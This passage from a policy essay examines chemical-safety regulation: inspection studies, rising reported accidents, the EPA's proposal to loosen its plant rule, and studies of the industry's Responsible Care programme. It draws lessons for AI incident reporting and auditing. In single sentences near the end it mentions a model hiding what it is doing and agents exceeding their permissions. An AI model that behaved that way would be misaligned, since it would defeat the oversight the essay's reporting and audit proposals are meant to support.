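The most convincing evidence on safety regulation comes from a study of workplace inspections in California, where the state's safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared the randomly inspected workplaces with similar ones that could have been chosen but were not. They reported in 2012 that injuries fell by about 9 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by about 26 percent more. This is good evidence that inspections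 prevent everyday injuries, but it may not apply to explosions, since BP's injury rate at Texas City was low while the refinery was becoming more dangerous.

### The reported rise in deaths and injuries

In the summer of 2026, several outlets reported that chemical accidents were increasing. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) said that accidents causing injury or death had risen by "nearly 50 percent". The figure comes from *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026), a press release from PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, which counted 60 such accidents in 2021 and 89 in 2025. PCI's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026) repeated the calculation with a newer version of the data and found 91 in 2025, a rise of 52 percent.

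The data are reports to the CSB under its 2020 reporting rule, which applies to all kinds of sites. PCI points out that the database does not show which sites are RMP plants. Accidents at RMP plants could therefore have fallen until 2023 while accidents elsewhere rose. The CSB also revises the database every quarter and adds late reports, so the totals change. Coyle found that two incidents had disappeared from the January 2026 version without explanation.

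Fuller reporting could explain the whole rise. If the true number of these accidents stayed at 183 a year, the board's count from before its rule, companies reported about a third of them in 2021 and half in 2025. In December 2025, a CSB investigator said that reporting was "at an all-time high", according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. He was describing the number of reports received, which would rise if either accidents or compliance increased.

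Fatal accidents are a better guide, because a company is unlikely to overlook a death. Safety+Health reports 90 fatal accidents from March 2020 to the end of November 2025, or about eight every six months. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports 103 by May 2026, which is 13 more in about six months. The higher rate is worrying, but the numbers are small, and some of the 13 may be older accidents that the board added late.

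PEER blames ageing equipment for the rise and warns that loosening the RMP rule would make things worse. Equipment ages too slowly to explain much of a 60 percent rise in all reported accidents over four years. The proposed loosening can't have contributed to the rise, because it has not taken effect.

### Four changes of direction since 2017

The EPA tightened the RMP rule in January 2017. The amendments required some plants to study safer technology, and required plants that had an accident to investigate its root causes and hire an independent auditor. Before they took effect, the new administration delayed them by 20 months. A federal appeals court struck down the delay in 2018, calling it a "mockery of the statute". The amendments then took effect, but the EPA withdrew most of the main requirements in December 2019, before plants had to comply with them.

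The 2024 rule restored many of them and added others. The EPA justified it by arguing that serious accidents were continuing under the existing rule. Plants have until May 2027 to comply with most of the new duties, but in February 2026 the EPA proposed to remove or weaken nearly all of them.

The proposal was still pending when the Office of Management and Budget last updated its list of federal rules. An EPA spokesperson told Inside Climate News that the agency was working to finish the rule in late 2026, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

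Plants have therefore never had to comply with the most disputed requirements. No data could yet show whether the 2024 requirements reduce accidents, though the EPA now objects that recent data have not shown this. Supporters can't prove that the requirements would have worked either. The lowest accident counts in the EPA's series came after the 2019 loosening, but that doesn't show that the loosening caused them.

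The spokesperson also said the decline up to 2023 shows that plants "had successful prevention programs in place" before the 2024 rule. Those programmes had been compulsory since 1999. If they caused the decline, that supports the original rule but does not show whether stricter duties would reduce accidents further.

### What the proposed loosening would save

The EPA estimates that its proposal would save about $235 million to $242 million a year, depending on how it discounts future costs. Most of the savings would come from dropping the requirements on safer technology.

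| Requirement the EPA would remove or reduce | Estimated yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Adopting a safer technology or other safeguard | $168.7 million |
| Assessing whether safer technology is practicable | $27.0 million |
| The initial study of safer technology | $18.5 million |
| Giving information to the public | $12.7 million |
| Employee participation plans | $11.0 million |
| Independent audits after an accident | $1.9 million to $7.5 million |
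| Explaining declined safety recommendations | About $0.13 million |

The most expensive requirement applies to 662 refineries and chemical plants that have had a recent accident, are close to another such plant, or use hydrofluoric acid to make petrol. These plants would have to adopt at least one practicable measure, such as a less dangerous chemical, a blast wall, or an equally protective set of alarms and procedures. Replacing or modifying a hydrofluoric acid unit can cost between $50 million and $900 million.

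Accidents at these plants cost an average of $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The three safer-technology duties together would cost the plants $209 million a year, so the duties would have to reduce accident costs by at least 75 percent to pay for themselves. The EPA knows of no evidence for an effect that large. It also warns that a new process can bring new hazards.

This is the strongest part of the EPA's case, although ten years is too short a record to capture the worst disasters reliably. If a $5 billion disaster happens once in 50 years, it adds $100 million to the average yearly cost, but a ten-year record has about an 82 percent chance of missing it. Including it would lower the required reduction from 75 percent to about 55 percent, which is still a lot to expect, even though the EPA's cost figures omit some kinds of harm.

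The agency's argument that these plants are mostly safe already is weaker. The agency notes that 73 percent of the accidents with off-site effects happened at other plants. But the 662 plants are 6 percent of the total and had 27 percent of those accidents, about six times the rate of other plants. Part of that difference arises because a past accident is one of the ways a plant enters the group. The agency itself calls a past accident one of the best predictors of another.

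Independent audits are much easier to justify on cost. Property damage at RMP plants has averaged about $306 million a year since 2004, so audits costing $7.5 million would pay for themselves by preventing less than 3 percent of it. Requiring plants to explain why they declined recommendations costs only $130,000, and the answers would help the EPA find out which safety measures work. It makes little sense to demand the same strong evidence for this requirement that a regulator should want before imposing one that costs $169 million.

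Earthjustice, which opposes the proposal, also argues that the Clean Air Act, which tells the EPA to prevent releases "to the greatest extent practicable", does not allow the agency to accept the current level of harm. It also complains that nobody can reproduce the EPA's count of accidents because the agency did not publish its method or the exact dates. A group of states and local governments led by the California Attorney General (2026) objects that the EPA has not sufficiently justified changing the 2024 rule. The American Chemistry Council (2026), the industry's main trade association, welcomed the proposal as "data-driven" and pointed to its own safety programme, Responsible Care.

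### Two studies of Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, after Bhopal damaged its reputation. The trade association made participation a condition of membership, and companies promised to follow codes on pollution, process safety and other subjects. In its early years the programme had no independent checks and no real penalties for companies that ignored the codes.

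In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study of toxic emissions from several thousand plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for each plant's size and industry. Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, were dirtier than their competitors to begin with and then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, companies could join for the sake of their reputation and change very little.

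Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents instead and reached a more favourable result in 2013. After correcting statistically for the kinds of company that chose to join, they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds. That is a very large effect for a voluntary programme, and it depends on the correction being right, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

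In a companion study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised plants' toxic pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Both findings can be true because they concern different harms. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, stops production and brings lawsuits, so members had good reasons to follow the process safety code. An accident at one company also damages the reputation of the others, which gives them a reason to share what they know about preventing accidents. Routine emissions, by contrast, mostly harm other people and seldom make the news.

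Voluntary AI commitments will probably work best where a failure would quickly hurt the company that caused it. A developer loses a valuable asset if someone steals its model weights, so it has a strong incentive to keep its security promises. It has much less incentive to keep a promise to delay a profitable model that has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, particularly if a competitor might release one first. The company would suffer in a catastrophe too, but most of the harm would fall on other people.

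It will also be harder to find out whether the AI commitments work. King and Lenox could compare members with many similar companies outside the programme. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and six of the largest AI companies have signed the White House accord. In Europe, Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice, but comparing one company with the rest would show very little. Evaluators would instead have to check whether each company did what it promised, which would require access to its records.

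### The data AI regulators need from the start

The EPA has argued over the same requirements for nine years without collecting the evidence that could settle the matter. AI regulators are just beginning to receive reports, so they can still avoid this. For each incident and each large developer, they should record:

- how much people and companies use each model, for example in hours of work by AI agents, so that a regulator can calculate a rate (Earthjustice faults the EPA for having no such figures on plants' operating hours or production);
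- when the incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it reported it, with a dated copy of the whole database saved each year;
- whether the incident meets a core definition that stays the same even if the law changes;
- which safeguards the developer had in place at the time and what they cost.

Regulators should also keep collecting reports from developers for a few years after they fall below a threshold. Otherwise incidents could appear to decline only because companies have left the system. Researchers would need confidential access to records that name the companies, since California's yearly summary will omit the names and researchers can't use it to connect incidents with safeguards.

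A second source of incident data would let a regulator estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year. Auditors independently search a sample of activity logs covering all the developers and find 30 incidents, 20 of which the developers also reported. Developers have then reported two-thirds of what the auditors found. If they reported the same proportion of all incidents, the true total is about 60. The estimate would be too low if some incidents are hard for both groups to detect, which is likely when a model hides what it is doing. Even so, a regulator that repeated this every year could tell a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting much better than the CSB can.

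Regulators could also design new requirements to produce evidence of whether they work. One option in the EPA's proposal would keep independent audits for ten years, but only for plants with two accidents in five years, and would collect data on the results. The idea is good, but the design is weak because many plants would have no further accidents anyway. Of 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 65 percent had no other within ten years. If the EPA had sent an auditor to all of them and the audits had achieved nothing, the audits would still have appeared to work at about two-thirds of the plants.

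Randomly choosing which plants to audit first would solve this problem. AI has too few developers to divide into two groups, but a regulator could randomly choose which models, internal projects or months of activity the auditors examine. Catastrophes should be too rare to measure success, so the comparison would have to use near misses, such as agents exceeding their permissions. A company might prepare for an audit it knew about, so the auditors should give little notice.

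Establishing a baseline is the most urgent task, because one would be hard to reconstruct later. New York's reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027. When large developers register, the state's new office could ask them to list the incidents from 2026 that they would have had to report under the law. If the office waits until someone challenges the law, the companies may have deleted the logs.
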